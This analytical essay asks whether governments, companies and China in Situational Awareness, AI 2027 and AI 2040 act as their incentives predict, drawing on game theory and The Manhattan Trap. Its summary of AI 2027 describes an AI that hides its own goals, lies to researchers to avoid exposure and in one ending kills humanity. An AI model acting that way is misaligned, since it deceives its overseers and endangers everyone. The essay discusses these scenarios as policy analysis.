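# Would the Actors Behave as Written? Incentive Critiques of AI 2027, Situational Awareness and AI 2040

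## The scenarios and the test applied to their actors

In the debate over advanced AI, a scenario is a story of the coming years, with dates, in which governments, companies and AI systems react to one another. Three such scenarios have been unusually widely read. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, the most essay-like of the three, in June 2024. The AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters, published *AI 2027* in April 2025 and *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, in July 2026. All three concern superintelligence, an AI system much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. They also take seriously the possibility of an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in capability that begins once AI systems do the research that improves AI.

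Many critics dispute the technology, questioning when it will arrive, how fast it will advance, and whether such systems are possible at all. Other objections concern the actors' choices instead. Critics say that some of the heads of state, executives, spies and engineers in these texts would do better for themselves by choosing differently.

### Three plots

Aschenbrenner expects AI systems to take over AI research within a few years and superintelligence to follow soon after. His main actors are the American government, the American laboratories and the Chinese Communist Party. He argues that whoever leads gains a decisive strategic advantage, enough to impose its will on all rivals, and that a lead of only months might be enough. China can compete by building power plants and data centres faster and by stealing what the laboratories fail to protect. The outcome depends on whether Washington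 secures the laboratories and keeps a healthy lead, since a two-year lead would let it spend some of that time on safety but a two-month lead would leave no margin. Aschenbrenner considers a treaty fanciful because each side could break out of it too easily.

*AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project, imagines an American company, OpenBrain, leading a Chinese one, DeepCent, by about six months. OpenBrain concentrates on AIs that speed up AI research, and by early 2026 its algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI help. China has about 12% of the world's computing power for AI, and its leader begins to nationalise AI research in mid-2026. Early in 2027 Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and so gain a copy of the model. Over the same year OpenBrain automates its research and ends up with an AI that has goals of its own and hides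 them. Researchers catch it lying about work that could have exposed it, and the news leaks.

OpenBrain's leaders and senior Defense Department officials must then choose between continuing and going back to a weaker model, with China only a few months behind. The AI Futures Project notes in its plot summary that they would lose a lot of power by slowing down. If they race, the AI spreads through the government and the military, oversees a vast build-up of robots and kills all humans with a bioweapon. If they slow down, outside researchers help OpenBrain build a superintelligence that serves a small committee of company leaders and officials, and the outcome depends on how the committee uses it.

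*AI 2040* begins on a similar path, which would lead to superintelligence in 2030. AI dominates the American presidential election of 2028, and the candidates argue over five plans, which Kokotajlo, the group's executive director and also a former OpenAI researcher, described in an August 2026 interview with Lawfare. Plan D is to race at full speed. Plan C gives up a few months for safety while staying ahead of China. Plan B does the same and also holds China back, by anything from stricter export controls to sabotage or military strikes. Plan S shuts frontier development down. Plan A, which *AI 2040* recommends, is a deal with China in which each side slows down and can check that the other does too.

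The president proposes such a deal and China accepts, partly because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. The two countries then raise a shared ceiling on AI capability together, according to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and contributed some text to its successor. In the mid-2030s they stop at AIs roughly as capable as the best human minds and use them to work on making more powerful AIs safe. Superintelligence arrives in 2040. The scenario depends on Washington offering the deal and on Beijing accepting it and staying in it.

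### Forecast, exhortation, recommendation

Aschenbrenner forecasts a race and argues that the United States must win it. The AI Futures Project says that *AI 2027* aims for predictive accuracy and is "not a recommendation or exhortation". The year in the title was the single most likely year (the mode) for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do a human's range of tasks. The median forecasts, the dates by which AGI was thought as likely as not to have arrived, were later because the probabilities trailed off over many subsequent years. Replying to a reader on the project's blog, Kokotajlo recalled that his own median was 2028 and that his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2030 or 2032. The gap matters for any argument about incentives because a government with five years to react has options that one with eighteen months lacks.

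The AI Futures Project wrote AI 2027 one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until it reached an ending. It then scrapped that draft and repeated the process. The scenario drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AIs and decide what each does. More than 100 people commented, including dozens of specialists in AI governance and technical AI work. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the principle was to make a best guess, at each point, about what would most likely happen next.

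That description fits the race ending better than the slowdown. AI 2027 reached the race ending first, without aiming for it, and added the slowdown branch afterwards to show a more hopeful outcome as well. An author who has an ending in mind is more likely to make actors behave in ways that lead to it, so the slowdown branch deserves a closer look.

A chain of best guesses can also be unlikely as a whole. If a story has ten independent turning points, and the forecasters pick an outcome they consider 70% likely at each, the whole story has a probability of 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 3%. A critic who only points out that some actor could have done something else therefore tells the forecasters nothing new. The critic has to show that the other action was more likely at that point. Even then, the ending would quite often stay the same.

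*AI 2040* needs a different test, because the AI Futures Project presents it as "a recommendation, not a prediction". Astral Codex Ten describes an America that is wise "by narrative fiat" and rivals that must still behave believably and will thwart it when they benefit. The objection that no American president would follow the plan doesn't refute the advice, because advice is meant to change what its recipient does. The objection is relevant to whether the plan will happen, though, and one team member wrote in the discussion under *Additional research for Plan A* that the plan depends on the American government deciding to change the status quo and so "probably won't happen". An objection about China is much more serious, because if Beijing would gain by cheating and could get away with it, Plan A is bad advice even for an America that follows it exactly.

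The special treatment of America goes beyond assuming a wise president, however. *A short summary of AI 2040*, an unofficial digest, reports that AI 2040 predicts strong opposition from the leading AI companies but does not pursue the point after assuming that America acts optimally. Those companies have the same interests whoever is president. A plan addressed to the government can fairly assume the government's cooperation, but it is harder to see why it should also assume the companies' cooperation.

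Some scenarios leave out any action by the readers they are written for. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, five narratives from the British government's science office, contains no policy intervention by the UK government, so that officials can try out policies against each future. The government's inaction in these narratives is therefore not an error.

*Situational Awareness* has to meet both standards. If Aschenbrenner misreads what the United States and China stand to gain, the forecast of a race fails, and so does the main reason to try to win it. His readers may also include the actors he writes about, and a government that believes a race is inevitable has a reason to start racing. The same goes for *AI 2027*. Its readers number in the millions and include Vice President Vance, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, which introduces another interview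 with Kokotajlo.

### "Is the world in equilibrium?"

In October 2025, while working on *AI 2040*, the forecasters published the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*. It challenges anyone with a plan for AI to write a plausible story in which the plan makes the world better, and argues that many plans fail this challenge. One common fault is that an actor, for no apparent reason, does not follow its incentives. Someone who proposes an international safety agreement, for example, may forget that the signatories would race by default and are probably looking for ways out. As a test for this fault, the paper proposes asking "Is the world in equilibrium?", meaning whether every actor has already taken the actions that best serve its interests, given what the others do and the constraints it faces.

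Game theorists will recognise something close to a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which nobody gains by departing alone. Write $a_i$ for the action that a scenario gives to actor $i$, $a_{-i}$ for the choices of everyone else, and $U_i$ for how well actor $i$ expects the result to serve its interests. Actor $i$ has a *profitable deviation* if some other action $a_i'$ is open to it such that

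$$U_i(a_i', a_{-i}) > U_i(a_i, a_{-i}).$$

An actor has a profitable deviation when another action would serve it better than the one written for it, with the other actors' choices held fixed. Those choices have to include how the others would respond to the deviation. Otherwise an invasion would appear to have no downside, because the victim would carry on as if nothing had happened.

To apply the test, one asks what an actor wants, what it knows and what it can do, and then looks for a better move than the one in the scenario. In the mid-2026 of *AI 2027*, the Chinese leadership wants to close a gap of about six months, and a stolen copy of Agent-1, OpenBrain's research model, could speed up its work by nearly 50%. Its cyber forces think they can steal the model, but perhaps only once, since OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. Waiting would get them a stronger model, but by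 then the theft may be impossible. *AI 2027* has the leaders weigh this tradeoff, and either choice makes sense for them. In the same passage, Party members discuss blockading or invading Taiwan, where the possible gains and likely reprisals are both far larger and much harder to weigh against each other.

The group has found a flaw in its own story this way. It wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before either had an AI that could out-program the best humans. Then, according to the scrutiny post, it noticed that much of the technology for checking compliance did not exist yet, so a robust agreement would be much harder to reach. It therefore added a crash programme for verification earlier in the story. The AI Futures Project thinks tabletop exercises serve some of the same purpose, because each player pursues the goals of one role and the resulting story is roughly in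 equilibrium.

A reader objected under the post that the criterion "really goes out the window" with a president like Donald Trump, whose tariffs and export controls seem to follow ego or whim more than anyone's interest. The AI Futures Project replied that it does not believe the world is in equilibrium and uses the question as a sanity check. If a plan works only when a major actor goes against its incentives, it said, that counts against the plan but is not necessarily a dealbreaker, because the planner may have good reason to expect the president to be irrational in the way the plan requires.

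This seems right but incomplete. The objection also shows that "what the actor wants" should refer to what the person making the decision wants. Many policies make good sense for a country's leader even though they make little sense for the country. And a leader who really does act on whim is as likely to depart from a scenario's convenient plot as to follow it.

### Why an actor might do nothing

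The most troublesome cases are those in which an actor with a great deal to lose does nothing. In a footnote, the AI Futures Project allows that actors may fail to serve their own interests because they are ignorant, fail to coordinate or have not considered every possibility, but says "the reasons for this should be explicit". These three reasons are worth separating because different evidence counts against each.

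An actor may stay passive because it doesn't know what is happening. In *AI 2027*, the public is months behind what OpenBrain has internally, and a few months is a huge gap once AIs do the research. Ignorance explains a lot of passivity, but only until the information gets out. In the story, news of the lying AI leaks and causes an outcry, so anyone who stays quiet after that must have another reason.

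Or the actor may know but lack the hardware, legal authority or allies to act. Another reader of the scrutiny post complained that scenarios assume, without saying so, who may decide and who can override whom, and that many collapse because nobody in them has the legitimate authority to pause, verify or enforce. Coordination failures belong here too. Suppose a thousand engineers could stop a project by walking out together, but any one who left alone would merely lose a job. No single engineer gains by leaving, so staying is an equilibrium even though it is bad for all of them. A critic who says that the engineers would revolt has to explain how they would organise.

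Finally, an actor may have the knowledge and ability to act but not want to. The officials and executives at the branch point of *AI 2027* can stop racing, and have frightening if speculative evidence that they should, but they would lose power by stopping. If they keep racing, their behavior fits their incentives, so a critic can object only by arguing that the scenario is wrong about what they want, for instance that an executive fears death more than demotion.

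These reasons weaken over time at different rates. Secrets leak, and a country short of chips can learn to make its own, a possibility the scrutiny post lists among the "what if" questions a planner should face. Unwillingness may last as long as the stakes do. An objection that fails against a story set in 2027 can therefore succeed if the same story is extended to 2032, and *AI 2027* assigned most of its probability to years after 2027.

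### When an objection survives

An objection is a *surviving objection* if the authors concede it, if they write a later scenario differently because of it, or if their reply does not answer its central premise.

A change between scenarios does not by itself show a changed view of how the actors would behave. The default date for superintelligence moved from 2027 in *AI 2027* to 2030 in *AI 2040*. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the group is unsure of the date and wants its scenarios to cover different years, and that 2030 was the median of Thomas Larsen, who led the work on *AI 2040*. In the same interview, he named as a possible regret that almost nothing important happens in American regulation until the deal with China. In his view, serious domestic rules would more realistically come first and make the deal easier to get. That admission would count, because it concerns how an actor would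 behave.

An objection can survive the exchange between critics and authors and still be wrong, because authors sometimes concede too much or never answer a weak objection. Authors can also answer an objection well in 2025, only for a government to do in 2026 what the critic predicted.

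## Would the United States gain by racing, as Situational Awareness claims?

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to win the race to superintelligence and predicts that its government will take charge of the effort. Both the advice and the prediction depend on whether racing would still serve American interests once China responds.

### From the Gulf War to the Project

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner models his military case on the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition destroyed Iraq's army, the world's fourth largest, in 100 hours of ground fighting. The coalition lost 292 dead, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. He puts the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could matter as much, because billions of automated scientists would do decades of weapons research in that time. He argues that even a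 nuclear arsenal would not protect the loser. Better sensors could find hidden submarines, swarms of tiny drones could disable missiles before launch, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile. His argument depends on overcoming nuclear deterrence, because a country that can still destroy a few American cities can refuse American terms.

China's factories could already make 7-nanometre chips, the generation of Nvidia's A100, and Aschenbrenner expected those to be good enough to keep China in the race. He thought electricity would limit the largest computing clusters more than chips would, and in a decade China had added about as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. In his view, America's real advantage was in algorithms, and it might eventually be worth as much as having a cluster ten or even a hundred times bigger. But he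 thought security at the American laboratories was so poor that China could steal the algorithms or the finished model.

*Situational Awareness* therefore predicts a government project, described in the chapter *IV. The Project*. It expects the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027 and the project to be under way by 2027 or 2028. Its precedent is the spring of 2020, when American officials went from dismissing Covid to shutting the country down within weeks, and Congress spent more than 10% of GDP. The project need not mean literal nationalisation. The laboratories, the cloud companies and the government might form a joint venture, which the Pentagon would deal with much as it deals with Boeing. The laboratories would merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are in the original), Congress would pay trillions for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to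 a secure site. The paper calls its main claim descriptive, meaning that this will happen whether or not anyone likes it.

The scenario in Situational Awareness depends on every actor making difficult choices. The US government has to recognize the stakes in time, secure the laboratories, and later give up part of a hard-won lead to work on safety. The companies have to give up control of the most valuable thing they will ever make. Britain, Japan, South Korea and other allies have to pool their scientists and supply chains under American leadership, much as Churchill agreed to pool atomic research with Roosevelt. China's role is the strangest. It has to recognize the stakes early enough to mount an all-out effort, lose anyway, and then accept a deal in which it gives up its own superintelligence in return for non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits.

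### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept Aschenbrenner's premises but argue that they undermine his case for racing. They assume that superintelligence gives its first developer a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, understand this and care most about their own survival. Nobody would have a reason to race without these assumptions. But Katzke and Futerman argue that, under the same assumptions, a racing state has to get past three dangers to win: a war with its rival, a machine it may be unable to control, and a concentration of power at home.

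War becomes likely because China can follow the same reasoning. If an American project threatens to make China's nuclear deterrent worthless, Beijing has grounds to attack data centres or chip factories before the Americans finish. It might gamble that a limited attack, with cyberweapons or conventional missiles, would bring only a limited war. Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons China might not attack, and each weakens the case for racing. China might not realise what superintelligence means, but then the United States has nobody to race. The Americans might try to keep the project secret, but it would use too much power, hardware and staff to hide. Or China might think it could still win, but then the race is close and nobody has time for safety.

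Aschenbrenner wants to avoid a close race by building a lead of about two years. But a rival that knows it is two years behind has the most to gain from a strike. He predicts in a footnote that there will be a big incentive to disable enemy clusters before someone pulls irreversibly ahead, and he says the project must protect its data centres against sabotage or outright attack. His best answer is the deal, which Washington would offer once its victory was clear, partly to head off last-ditch attacks.

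A sceptical Chinese planner might reasonably doubt that this answer is enough. A country about to gain complete dominance can promise to leave its rivals alone, but nobody could hold it to that afterwards. Beijing would have to decide whether to believe the promise while it still had other options. Aschenbrenner's precedent is nuclear non-proliferation, in which America offered help with peaceful uses in exchange for restraint. That bargain worked on countries without the bomb, but it did not stop the main rival, the Soviet Union. Mateusz, writing on the forum LessWrong, counts the Soviet arsenal among the reactions that the Manhattan Project provoked.

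Katzke and Futerman do not estimate the probability of losing control of AI, but they argue that the conditions assumed in the case for racing would increase that risk. A system that could defeat a superpower's armies would also threaten its maker if it stopped obeying. The advantage would be decisive only if capability rose very fast, since otherwise rivals would catch up or intervene. That speed would leave little time to learn whether methods that control one model still work on the next.

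Aschenbrenner accepts most of this, and he wants the United States to have a lead so that it can stop for, say, six months at a critical moment. It is doubtful that the government would stop, because it would have raced in the belief that a few months might be decisive, and it would have to give up six of them when it was most afraid.

The remaining danger is that whoever controlled the system, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment, would have the same advantage over other Americans that America had over China. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a project meant to defend liberal democracy could end it. Aschenbrenner shares the worry about private companies, whose chief executives he thinks might be able to overthrow the government. He prefers a government project because courts, Congress and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained government power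 in the United States for centuries. He also suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials.

That is a good argument against leaving superintelligence to a start-up, but a much weaker one for trusting the government with it. Aschenbrenner warns that, after a Chinese victory, perfectly obedient robot soldiers and police would permanently end the risk of coups and rebellions. American robot soldiers would be no more likely than Chinese ones to refuse an illegal order unless someone had designed them to. He does not explain who would insist on that design during a race.

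### Is it a trust dilemma?

Even a terrible race can be hard to avoid. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and both end up worse off. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence is a trust dilemma instead. In this kind of game, each side would rather hold back if the other does, and races only because it fears that the other will. They illustrate it with these payoffs to one state:

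| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

Both holding back and both racing are equilibria here, so the states' task is to reassure each other. How much reassurance do they need? Write $p$ for a state's estimate of the chance that its rival will hold back. Holding back is then worth $10p$ to it and racing is worth $2p + (1-p)$, so it should hold back when

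$$10p > 1 + p, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \tfrac{1}{9}.$$

Racing is so bad, and mutual restraint so good, that a state should hold back even if it is only about 11% sure its rival will do the same. This is what Katzke and Futerman mean when they say that verification could be far from perfect.

The figures are only illustrative, however, and another example in their paper leads to a quite different conclusion. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't build, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will, which it considers as bad as losing control. If it cares only about survival, it will build. Restraint is safer only if the United States is more than 90% sure that China won't build. If the risks of war and tyranny raised the danger of racing from 10% to 40%, it would only need to be just over 60% sure. How reliable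 verification has to be therefore depends on how dangerous racing is, and Katzke and Futerman argue that racing is very dangerous but don't say how dangerous.

Aschenbrenner would reject the table. It gives a 2 to a state that races while its rival holds back, but he in effect puts that number above 10, because he thinks such a state wins everything. No amount of trust then makes restraint the better choice in a single round. He explains his reasoning in a footnote on arms control. When the Americans and Soviets cut their arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so a cheat who built a few more would have gained little. If both had cut to zero, a cheat could have threatened the other with ruin. He thinks an agreement on superintelligence would resemble the second case, since a head start of months might be decisive.

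Katzke and Futerman reply that a country racing alone does not win everything, because it still has to survive a strike, keep control of the AI and preserve its own institutions. This argument is stronger for countries than for their leaders. A concentration of power is a disaster for American democracy, but not for the person who ends up holding it, and the Chinese leadership might not see it as a loss at all. The two governments may therefore face different payoffs. If one of them sees a prisoner's dilemma, it has reason to race whatever the other does, so the other can't safely hold back even if it sees a trust dilemma.

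The speed of detection matters more than either argument implies. If inspectors would catch cheating within weeks, and winning takes a head start of months, cheating only restarts the race and alerts the rival. Restraint can then be worthwhile even with the payoffs Aschenbrenner assumes. If inspectors would need a year, he is right that breaking out of an agreement is too easy.

### If the advantage is modest

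Katzke and Futerman's argument no longer applies if superintelligence turns out to be merely very useful. They acknowledge that with gradual progress, other states could build their own systems and keep rough parity. China would then have less reason to strike, and engineers would have more time to solve problems of control. But Washington would also lose its reason to treat superintelligence as a prize that only one country can win. The result would be ordinary technological competition, which they do not oppose, so their criticism has little bearing on export controls, better security at the laboratories or new power plants.

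A LessWrong post by Mateusz addresses the modest case. He did the work at Convergence Analysis, a research group to which Katzke also belongs, so the post is not an independent check on *The Manhattan Trap*. Mateusz separates four claims that advocates of racing tend to conflate: that AI could in principle give a superpower a decisive advantage, that it would be good for the United States to have that advantage, that the United States can get it soon enough to justify the effort, and that racing for it is the best policy even after rivals react. The fourth claim does not follow from the first three, and he doubts that the advantage is achievable in practice.

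He points out that superior power often fails to get a country what it wants. The United States could not impose its preferred outcome in Vietnam, Afghanistan or Iraq. It did not attack the Soviet Union in the 1950s to keep its nuclear lead, nor North Korea in the early 2000s. Even Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme, took years to prepare, and China is a far harder target. He concludes that a race could leave both countries in a costly stand-off, with the United States unwilling to use its lead.

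This proves less than it seems to, because those were limited wars in which the United States never came close to using all its strength. A contest in which both sides feared for their survival would go differently. A government may also want a weapon mainly so that its rival is not the only one to have it. Mateusz is more persuasive about the danger of misjudging the advantage. China's decision to strike would depend on what it believed about the American project. If both governments wrongly thought the advantage decisive, they would risk war without the gain they expected.

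The closing chapter, *V. Parting Thoughts*, gives the tenets of what Aschenbrenner calls AGI realism: superintelligence is a matter of national security, America must lead, and "we need to not screw it up". But America doesn't have to lead just because superintelligence is a matter of national security. Nuclear weapons are a matter of national security too, and governments manage them partly by treaty. Officials could also choose to treat only some uses of AI as threats, such as automated hacking or help with bioweapons, and leave most of AI to commerce. A government that treats every advance as a military one encourages its rivals to do the same, and countries that fear domination by a single power have often joined forces against it.

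### If nobody can check compliance

If compliance cannot be verified, mutual restraint may still be the best outcome, but it isn't feasible because neither side can count on the other to comply. Racing would also be somewhat less dangerous. Katzke and Futerman expect war partly because a project would be too big to hide, but a state that could cheat unseen could also race with less fear of attack.

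Katzke and Futerman are optimistic that states could verify each other's compliance with an agreement on superintelligence. Arms control inspections often fail because they must show that a state is complying without exposing its other secrets. This problem is smallest when a weapon is easy to tell from civilian technology and when a country's army and economy do not depend on it. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence meets both conditions, because it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see and because nobody depends on it yet. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips would add protection. They concede in a footnote that verification gets harder if developers can spread training over many sites or need much less hardware.

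The argument's weak point is the claim that a superintelligence project looks different from ordinary business. The largest data centres train and run commercial models, which the companies increasingly use for AI research too. Satellite images can show where the data centres are, but not what their chips are computing.

Export controls have also failed to keep some restricted hardware from Chinese firms. *2028* (2026), a policy paper by Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, cites federal charges against a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people over the diversion of $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. It also cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asia. These cases arose under export controls, which Chinese firms want to evade, whereas a treaty would at least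 have Beijing's formal cooperation. Even so, inspectors who visited only sites in China would have missed the training runs in Southeast Asia.

### Could the essay start the race?

Richard Hanania, a political essayist, fears that Aschenbrenner's warnings could teach Beijing to think of AI mainly as a matter of national security. He sees little sign that it already thought this way. He argues that governments often copy their peers rather than calculate their own interests. For example, China might have embraced genetic engineering to raise a more intelligent population, but after an outcry among Western ethicists it imprisoned He Jiankui, the scientist who had edited the genes of human babies. Hanania thinks that if American officials came to regard AI as a weapon, Chinese officials would probably do the same.

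According to Hanania, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised this worry with Aschenbrenner, who called it a tough tradeoff and hoped that more Americans than Chinese would read him. He thus conceded the objection without resolving it. Hanania replies that Xi Jinping doesn't need to read Aschenbrenner, because it is enough for Washington to adopt the idea while Beijing watches.

The first half of that has partly happened. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how the United States might secure such a project, credits *Situational Awareness* with bringing the idea into the mainstream. In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Mateusz relays the journalist Garrison Lovely's criticism that the commission cited no evidence that China was seeking AGI to gain a decisive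 advantage.

Such talk changes little in a prisoner's dilemma, because both sides would race anyway. In a trust dilemma, it makes each side less confident that the other will hold back, and if that confidence falls far enough, racing becomes the sensible choice. Hanania's objection is therefore strongest if Katzke and Futerman are right that the race is a trust dilemma. If China copies its peers, as Hanania argues, it might also copy American restraint, and he is more hopeful than most about an agreement to slow down.

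### The forecast two years on

Two retrospectives on the Effective Altruism Forum compare the essay's forecasts with events. Both deserve some caution, because Harris (2026) had Claude do most of the analysis for *How did Leopold do?*, and *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) estimates that AI wrote more than 30% of its text. Harris found in March 2026 that the government's response was behind the forecast. The scorecard agreed in June, recording growing involvement by national-security agencies but no government project. Aschenbrenner's forecast runs to 2028, so he may still be right.

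Private investment has exceeded the projections in Situational Awareness. This weakens one of its reasons for companies to join a government project, since firms that can raise the money themselves have less need for trillions from Congress. They may still want the government's help against spies.

The evidence on China is harder to interpret. Harris says Aschenbrenner got most of his specific predictions right, including those about 7-nanometre chips and espionage, but underestimated how much Chinese companies would innovate on their own and how well open models would do. The scorecard puts the best open Chinese models three to six months behind the best American models and counts Aschenbrenner's forecast that open models would fade as a clear miss. A commenter replied that the gap is larger than it looks and that investors plainly still believe in proprietary models.

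Commenters on Harris's post questioned whether an arms race was happening at all. One agreed that Chinese companies had become much more competitive but saw little or no sign that China was pursuing AGI through ever larger training runs. Chinese spending was small by American standards, and Beijing was discouraging or delaying imports of Nvidia's H200 chips to help Huawei. A government that believed a few months could decide its survival would be unlikely to turn away chips for the sake of industrial policy.

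Anthropic's evidence also counts against the claim that China could outbuild America. The company cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Aschenbrenner expected electricity to matter more than chips. Electricity is one of China's strengths, but chips have turned out to be its bottleneck. China has had more success with stealing than with building. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers and train their own models on them, a practice known as distillation. Anthropic competes with these laboratories, but OpenAI and Google have condemned the practice too.

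If this account is right, China has had a better option than the all-out effort Aschenbrenner describes. It can let the Americans pay for the expensive discoveries and copy them some months later. Copying works for China as long as a gap of months is harmless, and it makes an American lead expensive to extend and hard to keep. It would stop working if AI research sped up so much that a follower could no longer catch up. We can't tell from the record so far what Beijing would do then.

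### What China does in Anthropic's 2028

Anthropic's May 2026 paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, Washington tightens export controls, stops distillation and promotes American AI abroad, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the other, Washington leaves the loopholes open, and China is only a few months behind, adopts AI faster and sells cheap systems around the world. Almost all of the difference between the scenarios comes from what America does. China takes whatever opportunities Washington leaves it and otherwise falls behind.

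Anthropic considers two ways China might respond to tighter controls, building its own chip industry or finding ways to do more with less hardware, but discounts both. It argues that China was spending heavily on chips years before the controls and still lags far behind. It also argues that finding better algorithms takes a lot of computing power, so the side with more chips tends to find them faster. These arguments are reasonable for the next two years but weaker over a decade, and Chinese innovations of the past two years are a reason for some caution even now.

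China does not try to slow America down. It does not retaliate against the controls, sabotage data centres or threaten anyone over the widening gap. In the favourable story, America's lead deters aggression and gives it leverage to win Chinese cooperation on AI governance and trade. This repeats Aschenbrenner's deal and his assumption that a losing rival will negotiate.

Anthropic is more careful than Aschenbrenner about what the leader would gain. It dislikes the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, and expects a continuing contest for advantage. If that is right, Beijing has less reason for desperate measures. But the company also expects AI to alter the balance of power among nations and calls 2026 a possible breakaway moment for America, and Chinese readers may remember that part better. It quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who wrote of Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic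 gave to selected partners in April, that China was still sharpening swords while the other side had mounted an automatic Gatling gun. Anthropic uses the remark to urge Washington to move quickly, but planners in Beijing could just as well take it as a reason to act before the gap widens.

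## Would Washington leave the leading company in charge, as in AI 2027?

Aschenbrenner expected a government project to take over the building of superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. *AI 2027* covers the same years, but OpenBrain's executives keep running the work. The president in the story knows more about their secret models than almost anyone outside the company and has legal means of taking control, yet he repeatedly stops short of doing so. A real president might take control, and voters, legislators and judges might not let him leave the company in charge.

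### The government month by month

In AI 2027, the government starts as OpenBrain's customer when the Defense Department quietly hires the company in late 2026 for hacking, data analysis and research. In February 2027, OpenBrain shows officials Agent-2, a model that hacks almost as well as the best humans and can run in thousands of copies at once. AI rises from fifth to second among the administration's priorities. Someone suggests nationalising OpenBrain, and a staffer writes the president a memo with options ranging from business as usual to a full takeover. The president's advisers, all technology industry leaders, argue that nationalisation would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". He settles for adding security requirements to OpenBrain's contract.

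The requirements come too late, and Chinese spies steal Agent-2. The White House then puts military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team and orders cyberattacks on DeepCent. By May the president has seen an early version of the next model, and he and his advisers agree that AGI is probably imminent. The government now demands security clearances for everyone working on OpenBrain's models, and the company sidelines or fires some foreigners and some people who sympathise with AI safety. In July the trailing American companies lobby for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but the president already supports the company. By then 60% of Americans disapprove of OpenBrain and 25% approve.

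In August the White House concludes that the United States would lose to China if it slowed down. It offers the public job training and unemployment insurance and concentrates on the arms race. Officials tighten export controls, wiretap OpenBrain's employees and draft more drastic plans. One plan would use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct private industry for national defence, to take the data centres of OpenBrain's American rivals and give them to OpenBrain. This would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. The Pentagon also draws up a plan to attack Chinese data centres. A much smaller group considers what to do if an AI goes rogue, and officials agree with OpenBrain on an emergency shutdown system.

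After the leak about Agent-4 in October, officials worry about OpenBrain as well as its AI, because the company is becoming too powerful and its aims may differ from the country's. They consider replacing the chief executive with someone they trust, but drop the idea when employees protest. Instead they set up an Oversight Committee on which several officials sit beside the company's leaders. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down in the slowdown ending. Two members changing their votes would reverse either result, and the AI Futures Project does not explain how the officials voted in either ending.

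The government's later role depends on the ending. If OpenBrain races, its leaders ask the president in November why America should stop while it is winning, and he nods. If OpenBrain slows down, the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the five trailing companies' AGI projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. Their executives join its leadership. The enlarged committee has five to ten executives and five to ten officials, including the president, and all of them must approve any change to the document that sets out whose orders the AIs follow. The AI Futures Project calls this "soft nationalization".

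The government in AI 2027 spies, sabotages, vets staff and prepares for war, so it is puzzling that it never uses its power against OpenBrain. Nearly everything it does before October protects the company's secrets or its lead. Even in the slowdown ending, it shares control with the executives and doesn't remove them.

### Why the president holds back

One reason is that the president depends on OpenBrain for information. At the start of 2027, about 200 OpenBrain staff and 50 officials know what Agent-2 can do, according to the AI Futures Project, and only five of those officials come from the AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body. In August the president, who is used to people flattering him and later betraying him, wonders whether the AIs might be doing the same. OpenBrain assures him that its systems are thoroughly tested and fully obedient. Given his suspicion, one might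 expect him to get a second opinion from someone with no stake in the answer.

He also has a less disruptive option than nationalisation. The Oversight Committee puts officials inside the company without taking it over or stopping its research, and he could have created it in February. It seems he would have been better off doing so, because he would have gained more control without giving up much of America's lead. The scenario explains the delay in February, when AI was speeding up research only two or three times and officials could think of it as equivalent to good personal assistants. That explanation no longer works by August, when the White House knows that AIs dominate the research. The president still waits two months, until a newspaper story forces him to act.

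Fear of China explains why the president wouldn't want to slow OpenBrain down in August. It is a less convincing explanation in November, when China's leader offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause and most Americans favour negotiating. *Review: AI 2027*, an essay in *Inference Magazine*, objects that the scenario's American leaders are far too cavalier about nuclear stability. It argues that great powers fear anything that might undermine deterrence, and that nobody in charge would be jubilant at the prospect of a decisive victory. The president may value such a victory more than the concessions, but he would have to believe he could get it without a war, and by then much of his advice on that question comes from OpenBrain and its AI.

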